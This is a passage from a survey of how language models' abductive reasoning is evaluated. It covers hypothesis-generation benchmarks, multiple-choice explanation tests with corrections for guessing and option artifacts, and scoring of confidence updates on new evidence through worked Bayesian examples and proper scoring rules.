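Both hypotheses make a prediction for every input, so each has a generalizability of 3/3 = 1. Together they make four different predictions for three inputs, so γ = 4/3. They share two of those four predictions, so β = 1 − 2/4 = 1/2. If the model added an exact copy of f₂, γ would stay at 4/3, but β would fall to 1/3 because one of the three pairs, the two copies of f₂, would have a distance of zero.

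The researchers tested nine models, including o1, o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They took 100 problems from each of four datasets of puzzles about grids, lists and objects, and varied how many observations the model saw, for a total of 1,500 problems. The model proposed one hypothesis at a time, and could see its earlier ones, until it had produced three bad ones. A hypothesis counted as bad if it would not run, contradicted an observation, or repeated at least 80% of the predictions of earlier hypotheses.

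The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 (35%) were consistent. Most of the rest contradicted at least one observation. The strongest models, o1 and o4-mini, produced about two to four more consistent hypotheses per problem than the others. Among the open models, size was only weakly related to diversity. Generalizability averaged about 95%, so it barely distinguished the models.

According to the paper, scoring against reference answers marks about 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong, where "equally plausible" means consistent with the observations the model saw. The researchers checked these hypotheses against one to four further observations from the same puzzle, which the model had not seen. Fewer hypotheses passed as the number of hidden observations grew, but some passed even with four, and these still made different predictions from one another. In ACRE, where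 the solver must work out which objects switch a device on, the hypotheses that passed made an average of about 1.5 different predictions per input, out of a possible two.

A hypothesis that fails a hidden observation is false, so a benchmark should not accept it as the true explanation. But the model could not have known that from the observations it saw, so the 80% figure is a good reason not to count such cases as failures of generation. The figure doesn't show that the models found the true explanation and got no credit for it.

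### What GEAR leaves out

GEAR gives credit for predictions about unseen inputs, whether or not they are right. For the earlier inputs 1, 10 and 100, the rule "answer 1 for these three numbers and 2 for everything else" is consistent and makes a prediction for every number. Replacing the 2 with each number from 3 to 11 gives nine more such rules. On a sample space of 1,000 numbers that includes the original three, these ten rules would have a γ of 9.97 out of a possible 10 and a β above 0.99. They would earn nearly the highest possible score, although each one just lists the observed answers and assigns an arbitrary number to every other input.

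The researchers offer some evidence that higher scores go with truer hypotheses. When they compared pairs of consistent hypotheses, in most settings the one with the higher GEAR score was more likely to pass the hidden observations. But part of each score depended on how much the hypothesis differed from a small set of earlier ones, and the researchers had discarded every set that contained a hypothesis that passed. The remaining earlier hypotheses had therefore all failed the hidden observations, which gave an advantage to any hypothesis that disagreed with them.

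Models trained using GEAR scores became more accurate on held-out puzzles. The share of problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 0.4% to 6.5%. But training also taught the model to follow the required format, raising its compliance from 15% to 97%, so better hypotheses probably account for only part of the gain.

GEAR also does not test validation. The original datasets separate the observations that a solver sees from those that test its answer, but GEAR pools them and draws the model's observations from the pool. The experiments above used hidden observations to check the hypotheses only after the models had finished, so no model had to reconsider a hypothesis after seeing one of these observations.

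The method also works best when hypotheses are programs, which can be run to get their predictions. The paper acknowledges that for a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "a pipe leaked", a model or tool would have to work out what it implies for the water meter, and errors in that prediction would then affect the generation score much as a judge's errors do.

### Covering a known set of hypotheses

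GEAR measures how varied a model's hypotheses are, but not how many valid ones the model missed. *HypoSpace* can measure this because its tasks are small enough for a computer to list every hypothesis that fits the observations. The model usually gets as many attempts as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of its proposals that fit the observations, uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal, and recovery is the share of all valid hypotheses that it found. If there are five valid hypotheses, A to E, and a model proposes A, A, B and two different invalid ones, its validity is 3/5, its uniqueness is 4/5 and its recovery is 2/5.

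The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on causal graphs, three-dimensional block structures and Boolean rules of inheritance. On the hardest Boolean tasks, 68% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, compared with 65% of GPT-5's. But GPT-5 recovered 48% of the valid hypotheses and GPT-4o only 14%, because GPT-4o kept repeating itself. An evaluator who checked only whether each proposal fitted the data would have wrongly ranked GPT-4o above GPT-5.

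GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered nearly all the valid hypotheses on the original causal and block tasks. When the researchers raised the number of valid hypotheses to 160 on the causal task and 125 on the block task, every hypothesis these three models proposed was still valid, but they recovered only 58% to 79% of the valid ones.

The paper explains how a model can propose only valid hypotheses but find few different ones. Suppose the model draws hypotheses independently, and a small group of K hypotheses has a combined probability of α. After N draws, the expected number of different valid hypotheses is at most K + N(1 − α). If five out of 100 valid hypotheses have a combined probability of 99%, then 100 draws will find no more than six on average, even if every draw is valid.

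The rules that models favour tend to be simple. In one analysis of the Boolean task, none of the seven models found a valid rule with more than three operators. Asking for rules at each level of complexity helped Grok-4 find 17% of the complex ones, but it lowered GPT-5's overall recovery from 38.5% to 30.8%.

An evaluator must also decide when two hypotheses are the same, and benchmarks use different rules for this. HypoSpace would count "x and y" and "not (not x or not y)" as two hypotheses because they have different structures, even though they always give the same result. GEAR would count them as one. HypoSpace's approach has some appeal if the aim is to find competing mechanisms, since two mechanisms can give the same results on every available test. But it can also reward a model for rewriting one idea in several ways.

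### Rewarding simplicity

HypoSpace counts a model's neglect of complex hypotheses as a gap in coverage. Sun and Saparov's benchmark, InAbHyD, takes nearly the opposite approach and rewards the simplest explanation. It describes invented worlds in which, for example, Amy, Jerry and Pamela are all "dalpists" and all "rainy", and the model should propose that dalpists are rainy. Because the words are invented, the model can't rely on what it remembers about real categories.

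A model's answer has weak accuracy if its hypotheses explain all the observations, and strong accuracy if they exactly match the simplest set, which the designers removed from the description of the world. A third measure, quality, is the average number of times each hypothesis serves as a premise in deriving the observations, divided by the same average for the simplest set. An answer that fails to explain the observations gets a quality score of zero.

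In the paper's example, the simplest set has three hypotheses, each used three times, so the average is 3. Where this set has the single hypothesis that all rodents are mammals, a model proposes two, that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals. It also adds an unnecessary claim that cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses are used 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3, or 0.67. If the model had repeated the nine observations as its hypotheses, it would have had full weak accuracy but a quality of only 1/3.

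The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. When the world had one level of categories and only one hypothesis was missing, all of them exceeded 80% on both kinds of accuracy. When several hypotheses were missing and the researchers added a second level, accuracy for most models fell from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of missing hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama3-70B, but they too explained the observations much more often than they found the simplest explanation. The most common error was adding unnecessary hypotheses.

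The quality score matched the human majority's choice of hypothesis on 79% of the annotators' questions, compared with 51% for a rule based on length. This supports using the score to measure what people consider a good explanation. It doesn't show that simpler explanations are more often true, because the designers of these worlds made the simplest set correct.

### Changing the premises

A model may produce a good explanation because its training data included an explanation of the same situation. Evaluators can make recall less useful by changing a fact and asking for a new explanation. For example, if the wet floor is in a cabin with no plumbing, a model that still proposes a burst pipe is repeating a familiar answer without accounting for the new fact.

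*Counter-Hypothesis Generation* (Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task of this kind, in which a model must propose hypotheses that remain consistent with altered premises. Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 showed notable limitations. One expert annotated the test set, so it still relies on one person's idea of a good explanation. The task still tests generation, because the model forms a hypothesis from the changed facts and does not have to revise its confidence in an earlier one.

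### When to score one hypothesis and when to score several

Before choosing how to score, an evaluator should list the hypotheses that fit the observations the model will see. If only one is acceptable, it makes sense to score whether the model finds it. If several are acceptable and someone will be able to test them, the evaluator should score a set of proposed hypotheses.

Sometimes several hypotheses remain, but the user can act on only one. It is then right to score a single answer, but the score measures selection as well as generation. Selection can still affect the score when a model is asked for a set of hypotheses. In some HypoArena runs, models worked out several plausible lines of explanation and then left most of them out of their final answers.

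How complete the set needs to be depends on its use. The HypoSpace paper suggests that a model with high validity and low recovery may be good enough when a user needs only a few plausible ideas, but not when missing a mechanism could mislead later research. In some investigations, more ideas add little. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which concerns explanations of language models' behaviour, points out that investigators often suspect the usual causes, such as a model recognising that it is in a test, before they begin. They need help telling those causes apart.

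An evaluator who scores a set of hypotheses should fix its maximum size in advance, and report both how many hypotheses were valid and how many of the valid ones were distinct. If the set will be used to decide what to test next, two hypotheses that predict the same result for every available test should count as one.

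## Scoring the choice among supplied explanations

An evaluator can avoid marking open-ended explanations by asking the model to choose from a list. The evaluator then only has to compare the choice with an answer key, so marking is exact. But the list also helps the model, because it contains the right explanation and its wording sometimes reveals which one is right.

### Two selection tests

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, built ART from five-sentence stories, using the first and last sentences as the observations, O₁ and O₂. In one item, the narrator's wife has a public holiday off, and later the couple spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The model has to choose between two hypotheses: they went cycling by a lake that day, or they had no time to do anything. The bike ride is more plausible because it uses the day off and leaves them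 tired. The other hypothesis is still possible, since a couple who spent the day on errands could also end it on the couch.

Crowdworkers wrote plausible hypotheses, and other crowdworkers changed up to five words in them to make implausible ones. From several of each, an algorithm kept a pair that was hard for BERT, an early language model, to tell apart. This cut BERT's accuracy from over 88% to about 69%. The majority vote of three people matched the answer key on 91.4% of items.

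Bhagavatula and colleagues describe the task as picking the hypothesis h with the highest probability given both observations, where

P(h | O₁, O₂) ∝ P(O₂ | h, O₁) · P(h | O₁)

In one example, Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas (O₁) and leaves very frustrated (O₂). The two supplied hypotheses are that the cashier was rude and that the store had only corn tortillas. A rude cashier would explain any shopper's frustration, so a model that uses only O₂ may choose that hypothesis. Taking O₁ into account makes the lack of flour tortillas the better explanation, because Carl came to buy them.

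The evidence in each ART item is two sentences long. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) uses much longer cases, 191 mysteries from a puzzle website that average about 1,200 words. Of these, 160 have four answer options, 30 have five and one has three, so a random guess is right about 24% of the time.

In one mystery, a salesman finds a customer stabbed to death in a fitting room at 11:10, after seeing him alive at 10:36. One of the four suspects had left the fitting room by then, another never tried anything on, and a third was placing an order at the register. The culprit in the answer key is the fourth, Justin, who entered the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying anything.

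Visitors to the website solved 47% of the mysteries on their first attempt, and the ten best solvers solved 80% to 90%. GPT-4 solved 38% in the original experiments. In *AbductionBench*, the best model solved 73.3% of a sample of 50.

### How much harder it is to propose than to choose

*AbductionBench* adapts 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and everyday reasoning, to a common interface. Salimi and colleagues tested eight language models, from small Qwen and Gemma models to GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on 50 items from each dataset. Twenty-one datasets give the model all the evidence at the start, and the researchers ran these with and without asking for written reasoning. The other six reveal evidence over several turns.

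On the two datasets that allow a direct comparison, models scored lower when they wrote an explanation than when they chose one. The average fell from 84.5% to 38.2% in ART, and from 82.8% to 47.5% in e-CARE, where a model chooses which of two events caused a third.

The selection averages include Jev, a decision system that picks from options and cannot write explanations. Leaving it out lowers the ART average by only about 0.1 points. Jev scored 86.7% on ART, so a system can do well on this test without being able to propose explanations. It scored only 36.0% on the long True Detective cases.

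Salimi and colleagues' earlier survey, *Wiring the 'Why'*, reports a similar gap for DDXPlus, a dataset of patient cases. GPT-5.4 included the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked a list of candidates, and 63.0% of the time when it had to name three diagnoses itself. It scored highest of the eleven models in both formats.

### Why the gaps are not clean measurements

Guessing accounts for part of the gap. A model that chooses at random gets half of the ART items right, but a model that writes random explanations gets almost none right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the items and guesses evenly among m options on the rest. Its accuracy r is then k + (1 − k)/m, which gives

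k = (r − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

For ART, m is 2, so the corrected score is (0.845 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.69.

| | ART | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing, as measured | 84.5% | 82.8% |
| Choosing, corrected for guessing | 69.0% | 65.6% |
| Proposing | 38.2% | 47.5% |
| Gap before correction | 46.3 points | 35.3 points |
| Gap after correction | 30.8 points | 18.1 points |

Correcting for chance removes a third of the gap on ART and about half of it on e-CARE. For a top-three score with m candidates, the chance level is 3/m. If a DDXPlus case had ten candidate diagnoses, the correction would hardly change GPT-5.4's score of 98.7%, but it would lower the score of the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, from 70.0% to 57%.

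The formula assumes that a model either identifies the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out one of four suspects guesses among three, so the formula counts some of its correct guesses as answers it identified. A model that picks plausible wrong options can score below chance, which makes its corrected score negative.

The scoring rules for written explanations make a larger difference. In *AbductionBench*, an LLM judge compares each written explanation with one reference and must give a zero to any that "names a different cause". A story about a picnic would fail if the reference was a bike ride, even if it explained equally well why the couple was tired. The judge in the survey instead decided whether an explanation validly connected the two observations. Under that rule, GPT-5.4 scored 94.0% on ART when writing explanations and 87.2% when choosing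 them. The gap reversed, with nine of the eleven models doing better at writing than at choosing.

The survey's rule may be too lenient, since its judge could accept explanations that merely sound reasonable. But requiring a match with the single reference seems too strict. In another of the survey's comparisons, a judge rated GPT-5.4's explanations above the human-written reference in 71.3% of cases, and a matching rule would reject many of these explanations.

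People also disagree about the answers. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), in *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?*, argue that ART's labels depend on unstated assumptions that differ from person to person. The majority vote of three people differed from ART's answer key on 8.6% of items. Del and Fishel concede that, for their hardest mysteries, the best explanation people give may differ from the one the author intended. Disputed answer keys affect selection scores too, but less severely, because the model has only a few options and can often pick the one the author intended.

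The two formats sometimes also involve different tasks. In e-CARE's published generation task, the model receives both the cause and the effect and has to state the principle that connects them. In the wet-floor example, the model would be told about the leaking pipe and asked why leaks make floors wet. A good answer wouldn't show that the model would have thought of the leak. The 35-point gap on e-CARE may therefore be partly due to this difference in task.

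The DDXPlus comparison has a similar weakness. The survey's ranking score comes from 400 cases and its generation score from 200. When a model names its own diagnoses, the judge rejects any that are broader or narrower than the reference. A model that ranks supplied diagnoses cannot make this mistake because the list includes the exact name.

How much a model reasons before answering also affects its score. Asking Qwen-3.5-4B to write out its reasoning raised its ART selection score from 71.3% to 87.3%. The same request lowered scores on several open-ended generation tasks, so the gap between formats can depend on the prompt. For datasets that reveal evidence over several turns, the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning or, where they couldn't, set it to the minimum. On DDXPlus, one of these datasets, models averaged 32.5% even though they chose from supplied diagnoses.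 Comparing that figure with the survey's 98.7% would mix up the effects of gathering evidence, limiting reasoning and requiring one answer instead of three.

A fairer comparison would use the same items, models and reasoning settings in both formats, and would credit any written explanation that independent experts had accepted for that item. It would also need to correct the selection score for guessing. None of the three comparisons above meets all these conditions, so they support the claim that a list usually makes the task easier but do not show by how much.

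### Answering from the options alone

A model may also find the right option without using the observations. Bhagavatula and colleagues checked for this by training BERT on parts of each ART item. With only the two hypotheses, BERT scored 59.5%, where guessing would score about 50%. Adding the second observation raised the score to 66.6%, and including both observations raised it to 68.6%. The first observation therefore added only two points, although the task is supposed to require combining both observations.

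Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) later found in *Artifacts or Abduction* that language models can do this without special training. They removed the questions from three general multiple-choice benchmarks and gave four models only the options and a few solved examples. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 points.

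Memorisation was probably not the main cause, because the models scored near chance on prompts that only a model that had memorised the test could answer. The models often did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, which suggests that they were comparing the options. For example, a model may choose an even number because the other three options are odd.

The models could also sometimes work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues asked Llama 2 to infer a question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which it chose the right option and its question could be answered from the list. In 42% of these, the inferred question meant the same as the original. This is abductive reasoning of a sort, since the model is explaining why someone would offer those options. But in a test like ART, the model would be reconstructing a story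 instead of explaining the one it was given.

These models are old, but larger ones tended to do better from the options alone, so there is little reason to think the problem has disappeared. Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting the options-only score alongside the ordinary one. The options-only score can also replace the chance level in the correction for guessing. If a current model scored 59.5% on ART without the observations, as BERT did, an ordinary score of 84.5% would become (0.845 − 0.595) / (1 − 0.595), or about 62%, instead of 69%.

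They also recommend producing right and wrong options in the same way. The highest options-only score came from HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) may have a similar problem. It extracted the main hypothesis from each of 1,386 scientific papers and had models compare it with 15 rivals that a language model wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the paper's hypothesis in 81.6% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. An evaluator could repeat the comparisons without the research question to find out how much of this preference came from differences in style.

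*ResearchBench* controls for the order of the options by presenting every pair in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B chose a different hypothesis on 92% of pairs when the order was reversed, and many models mostly preferred whichever hypothesis came first. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% over both orders, so its average score doesn't distinguish it from a model that guesses.

Reporting how often a model is right in both orders is more informative. GPT-4o was right in both orders on 27% of pairs, although its accuracy was 59.6%. It was wrong in both orders on 11.5% and changed its answer on the rest. Llama-3.1-70B was wrong in both orders on 52.7% of pairs, so it often chose the composed rival regardless of order, possibly in part because ten of the 15 rivals drew on some of the same ideas as the paper's hypothesis.

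### When every option is wrong

Even a perfect selection score would not show whether a model can gather evidence or revise its confidence in a hypothesis, because the model receives no new evidence after it sees the hypotheses. In the fitting-room mystery, the store detective reviews the security tapes before naming the killer, but the solver cannot. GPT-5.6-Luna wrote that it needed the footage to settle its doubts, and then chose the wrong suspect.

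The model also never has to determine whether the list includes the right explanation. Bhagavatula and colleagues acknowledge that any situation has a massive number of possible explanations, and they call the choice between two a simplifying assumption. Outside a test, the available explanations may all be false, which is why van Fraassen objected that the best of them may be only the best of a bad lot.

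One reply, associated with the philosopher Stathis Psillos, is that background knowledge directs reasoners to a few plausible candidates, as when a physician considers diseases known to cause a patient's symptoms. This defence is reasonable where the background knowledge is good, but an evaluator can check whether it holds for a given model by measuring coverage. On DDXPlus, GPT-5.4's three diagnoses omitted the right one in 37% of cases, although the strict matching rule probably inflates that figure.

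Lipton argued, against van Fraassen, that if scientists rank theories reliably, they must sometimes come up with true ones. Ranking well requires background theories that are at least roughly true, and scientists arrived at those theories by earlier inferences of the same kind. The argument is less convincing for language models because a model can learn its background knowledge from what people have written. It could therefore rank explanations well without being good at proposing them.

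Other philosophers weaken the rule of inference instead. Douven's encyclopedia entry on abduction discusses a version that accepts the best explanation only if it is good enough, and another that concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. The first version matters for testing because a reasoner who follows it should sometimes reject every option.

An evaluator can test whether a model recognizes that none of the supplied explanations is right by adding "none of these" to every item and, in some items, replacing the right option with another wrong one. To compare two models, the evaluator could give each of them 100 ordinary items and 100 items with no right explanation.

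| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right explanation when it is listed | 80% | 70% |
| Answers "none of these" when it is not | 20% | 70% |
| Accuracy over all 200 items | 50% | 70% |

An ordinary selection test would rank model A higher. But when the list contains no correct explanation, model A accepts a false one four times out of five. The evaluator should report accuracy separately for lists with and without a correct explanation, because a model that always answers "none of these" would get 50% overall.

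*AbductionBench* includes a milder version of this test, a format that lets models select more than one option instead of telling them to choose exactly one. Models scored lower in this format, so some of their apparent skill at choosing depends on knowing how many answers are right. The average score on ART fell from 84.5% to 75.0%. Across the selection datasets, models lost 10.6 points on average, and the smallest, Qwen-3.5-2B, lost 27.7.

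ART could supply material for the full test, since its builders collected several implausible hypotheses for each story. But a hypothesis labelled implausible may only be less plausible than the alternative. If the bike ride were removed from the holiday item, for example, a model could reasonably accept that the couple had no time to do anything. People would therefore have to check that each remaining option fails. Mysteries are easier to adapt because they have one culprit. If Justin is removed from the list, the timeline still rules out the other three suspects. A model that answers "none of these" can also be asked who did it.

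## Testing a hypothesis against new evidence

A model that answers "none of these" has judged the options using evidence it already had. Few benchmarks measure how a model's confidence changes when it receives new evidence, and those that come close usually lack something an evaluator needs.

### What a validation item needs

The wording of the hypothesis has to stay fixed, because a model that rewords it has proposed a new one. The item also needs at least one rival hypothesis. A leaking pipe will probably make the meter run, but a running meter doesn't favor a leak over a spill if the meter would run just as often after a spill. "Anything else" can serve as the rival, but then someone has to estimate how likely the reading is under unnamed causes.

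The new evidence must not have been used to form the hypothesis. The evaluator also needs a reference for how confidence should change. If the test item gives the relevant probabilities, the evaluator can calculate that reference. Otherwise it has to come from expert judgment or from a large set of cases where the truth later became known.

The model should state its confidence before and after it sees the evidence. A model that is 90% confident in the leak after reading the meter may have been just as confident before.

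### Evidence that helped form the hypothesis

Philosophers disagree about whether, and why, it matters that a hypothesis came before the evidence. John Worrall argues that what matters is whether someone used the evidence to build the hypothesis, not which came first. Suppose the person with the wet floor sees that the puddle is deepest under the sink and concludes that a pipe there is leaking. On Worrall's view, the puddle's position supports the claim that if a pipe is leaking, it is the one under the sink. It doesn't support the claim that a pipe is leaking at all, because the person would have placed the leak wherever the puddle was deepest.

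Deborah Mayo looks instead at how severe the test was. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the result and probably would not have fitted if it were false. Evidence used to build a hypothesis usually, but not always, fails this standard. For example, a teacher who calculates from a class's exam marks that the average is 62 uses the same marks to build the hypothesis and to support it. The marks still strongly support it, because the calculation would have given a different result if the average were not 62.

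Many Bayesians, who treat confidence as a probability, reject the distinction. They hold that support depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and a leak makes a running meter equally probable whether the person thought of the leak before or after reading the dial. They can still explain why people distrust hypotheses built to fit the evidence. Someone who adjusts a hypothesis until it matches the facts may end up with one that was improbable from the start.

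Evaluators of language models don't need to settle this dispute. A model can nearly always write something that fits what it has seen, so fit is no evidence that a hypothesis is true. Suppose all of a model's hypotheses fit the observations it saw, and 20% of them are true. Checking the fit leaves that share at 20%. Suppose also that true hypotheses correctly predict a hidden observation 90% of the time and false ones 30%. Of 100 hypotheses, 18 true ones and 24 false ones pass this test, so 43% of those that pass are true. A Bayesian who could weigh every hypothesis on its merits might not need the hidden observation, but an evaluator with thousands of machine-written hypotheses does.

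Leaving an observation out of the prompt doesn't always make it new to the model, because the training data may have included it. If a benchmark uses a published experiment as new evidence, the model may have already learned the result when it formed its hypothesis.

### The wet floor in numbers

Suppose that either a leak or a spill wet the floor, but not both, and that the person starts with a confidence of 0.3 in the leak and 0.7 in the spill. If a pipe leaked, the chance of a running meter is 0.8, since a slow drip might not turn the dial. If someone spilled water, the chance is 0.05, since the house could have an unrelated leak elsewhere. Bayes' rule gives the new confidence in the leak:

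P(leak given a running meter) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.24 / 0.275 ≈ 0.87

Out of 1,000 such houses, a leak would have wet the floor in 300 and a spill in the other 700. The meter would be running in 240 of the houses with a leak and 35 of the houses with a spill. So 240 of the 275 houses with a running meter, or 87%, would have a leak.

The running meter is 16 times as probable under the leak as under the spill (0.8 / 0.05). This likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. Multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 16 gives 48 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.87.

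An evaluator can build other items by changing only the observation. Each row below starts from a confidence of 0.3 in the leak.

| New observation | Chance if a pipe leaked | Chance if someone spilled water | Likelihood ratio | New confidence in the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meter runs | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.87 |
| The meter is still | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| A pressure test finds every pipe sound | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
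| A damp detector reads on the line between damp and dry | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.34 |
| The quarterly water bill arrives | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.30 |

The still meter counts against the leak without refuting it, while the pressure test effectively refutes it. The damp detector's result is inconclusive. It could have distinguished between the two causes but did not, and a model may mistake such a result for a conclusive one. The water bill is irrelevant, but a model that responds to shared vocabulary may become more confident in the leak because the bill mentions water.

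The first two rows also provide a check that needs no reference. Before anyone reads the meter, there is a 0.275 chance that it is running and a 0.725 chance that it is still. Averaging the two new confidences with these weights gives 0.275 × 0.873 + 0.725 × 0.083 = 0.30, which is the starting confidence. Any coherent reasoner's new confidences, weighted by its own chances for each reading, must average to its starting confidence. An evaluator can therefore ask a model, in separate sessions, how confident it would be after each reading. If both answers are higher than its starting confidence, the model has made a mistake, whatever the right probabilities are.

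### Scoring direction, size and calibration

The direction in which confidence changes is the easiest part of an answer to score. Confidence in the leak should rise if the meter is running, fall if it is still, and stay within a small margin of 0.3 when the bill arrives.

The evaluator can score the size of an update by dividing the odds after the evidence by the odds before it and taking the logarithm. For a correct answer, this equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is 2.77 for the running meter. A model that moves from 0.3 to 0.6 has multiplied its odds by 3.5. The logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, so the model has made 45% of the change that the evidence warrants. This measure is fair to models with different starting points. A model that starts at 0.3 should end at 0.87, but one that starts at 0.5 should end at 0.94, so marking both against 0.87 would penalise the second for a correct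 response.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its hypotheses turn out to be true. For example, about 87% of the hypotheses to which it gives a confidence of 0.87 should be true. Evaluators usually score confidence with a proper scoring rule, which gives a model its best expected score when it reports its actual confidence. Scoring by the distance between the stated confidence and the truth (1 or 0) is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If the leak has a probability of 0.87, answering 0.87 gives an expected distance of 0.23, while answering 1 lowers it to 0.13.

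The Brier score avoids this by squaring the distance. If a hypothesis has a probability q and the model answers p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's answer, and the second is smallest when p equals q. The log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what turned out to be true, is also proper, and lower is better for both scores.

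| Confidence in the leak after the meter runs | Share of the warranted change | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0% | 0.439 | 1.096 |
| 0.60 | 45% | 0.185 | 0.562 |
| 0.87 | 100% | 0.111 | 0.381 |
| 0.99 | 196% | 0.125 | 0.595 |

Both rules give the correct answer the best score, but they rank the errors differently. Under the Brier score, 0.99 is a much smaller error than 0.60, while under the log score it is slightly larger, because the log score penalises confident errors heavily. The log score is the better choice for an evaluator concerned about models ruling out a true hypothesis too early.

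Calibration alone doesn't show that a model uses evidence. In the 1,000 houses, a model that ignores the meter and always answers 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the houses have a leak. But its Brier score, which is a proper score, is 0.21, worse than the score of about 0.086 for a model that updates correctly on every reading.

### Strengtheners and weakeners

The δ-NLI dataset, the best-known test of this step, scores only the direction in which new evidence changes a hypothesis's likelihood, not the size of the change. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) defines an update as a strengthener if a person would find the hypothesis more likely after learning it, and as a weakener if they would find it less likely. In one item, two men and a dog stand among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. Learning that they are holding pitchforks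 strengthens the hypothesis, and learning that they are studying a tour map weakens it.

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, labelled 78% to 86% of updates correctly after training, within two points of human performance on each part of the dataset. But it still scored 65% to 72% when given only the update, without the situation or the hypothesis, while always choosing the more common label would score about 51%. The crowdworkers who wrote the updates had evidently left clues in their wording. Removing only the situation lowered the model's score by at most two points. Ignoring the situation is sometimes reasonable, since "Tweety is a penguin" defeats "Tweety flies" even if the model isn't told that Tweety is a bird. Still, an evaluator should report the update-only score next to the ordinary one.

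Writing an update was harder than labelling one. People judged that 62% to 68% of GPT2-XL's updates worked as intended, compared with 78% to 87% of human-written ones. For 34% to 48% of inputs, the model proposed the same sentence as both a strengthener and a weakener of one hypothesis. Models have improved greatly since then, but the check for repeated sentences is easy to run and needs no answer key.

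δ-NLI is an incomplete test of hypothesis validation. Every update is meant to either strengthen or weaken the hypothesis, so a model never has to recognise irrelevant or inconclusive evidence. The items don't include competing hypotheses, and many of the hypotheses aren't explanations. For example, one part of the dataset consists of social norms, such as the claim that refusing help is rude. The labels also don't show how strong each update's effect is, although the researchers had workers rate this on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". An evaluator could use those ratings to check whether a model's confidence changes more for stronger updates.

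Other papers suggest ways to apply the same idea to numerical confidence. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) proposes that a sound measure of causal strength should rise when a supporting fact is added and fall when a defeating one is added. A model's stated confidence should do the same. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) studies whether models answer consistently when the wording changes. If the same meter reading shifts a model's confidence by a very different amount when reworded, some of the measured change is a response to wording.

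### Tests that end in a verdict

Some benchmarks that researchers class as validation have the model accept or reject a hypothesis without reporting how confident the model is. CauseLogics, which He and Chen describe, has 50,000 items at each of four levels of difficulty. The model receives premises, rules, a phenomenon and a possible cause, and decides whether the cause explains the phenomenon. The dataset was still in use in August 2026, when *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) included instructions for writing training examples from it. Under these instructions, the writer adds the possible cause to the premises and checks whether the rules then lead to the phenomenon.

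The earlier table calls this step prediction. Suppose one rule is that a leaking supply pipe makes the meter run when the taps are closed, and one premise is that the taps are closed. "A supply pipe is leaking" passes because the running meter follows from it. But a toilet that keeps refilling would also pass if the rules covered it, and the item wouldn't show which cause was real. CauseLogics can show whether a model makes the deductions that validation depends on, but the model receives no new evidence and has no confidence estimate to revise.

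*Black Swan* (2024) comes closer, using 1,655 short videos of surprising events, each cut into a beginning, a middle and an end. Annotators watched the beginning and wrote three guesses about what would happen next. They then saw the end, confirmed or rejected each guess, and replaced the rejected ones. Finally, they saw the middle and judged their explanations again. The hypotheses therefore came before the evidence that tested them, as Peirce required.

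Models received these hypotheses with the new footage and answered yes or no. When the beginning and end of the video were visible, GPT-4o was right 62.4% of the time and a human expert 85.3%. When the whole video was visible, the figures were 60.1% and 92.0%. The two conditions used different hypotheses, so GPT-4o's slightly lower score doesn't show that the extra footage hurt its accuracy. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

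A wrong answer here may come from misperceiving the video as much as from poor reasoning. On 150 related multiple-choice questions, the model LLaVA-Video gained 6.4 points when the researchers added human descriptions of the footage, and 10 points when they also added a comparison of the beginning and end. The yes/no format also doesn't record the model's answer before it sees the new evidence, so a model that accepts a true hypothesis after seeing the middle of a video might have accepted it from the beginning alone. Asking the same question at both points would show whether the new footage changed the answer.

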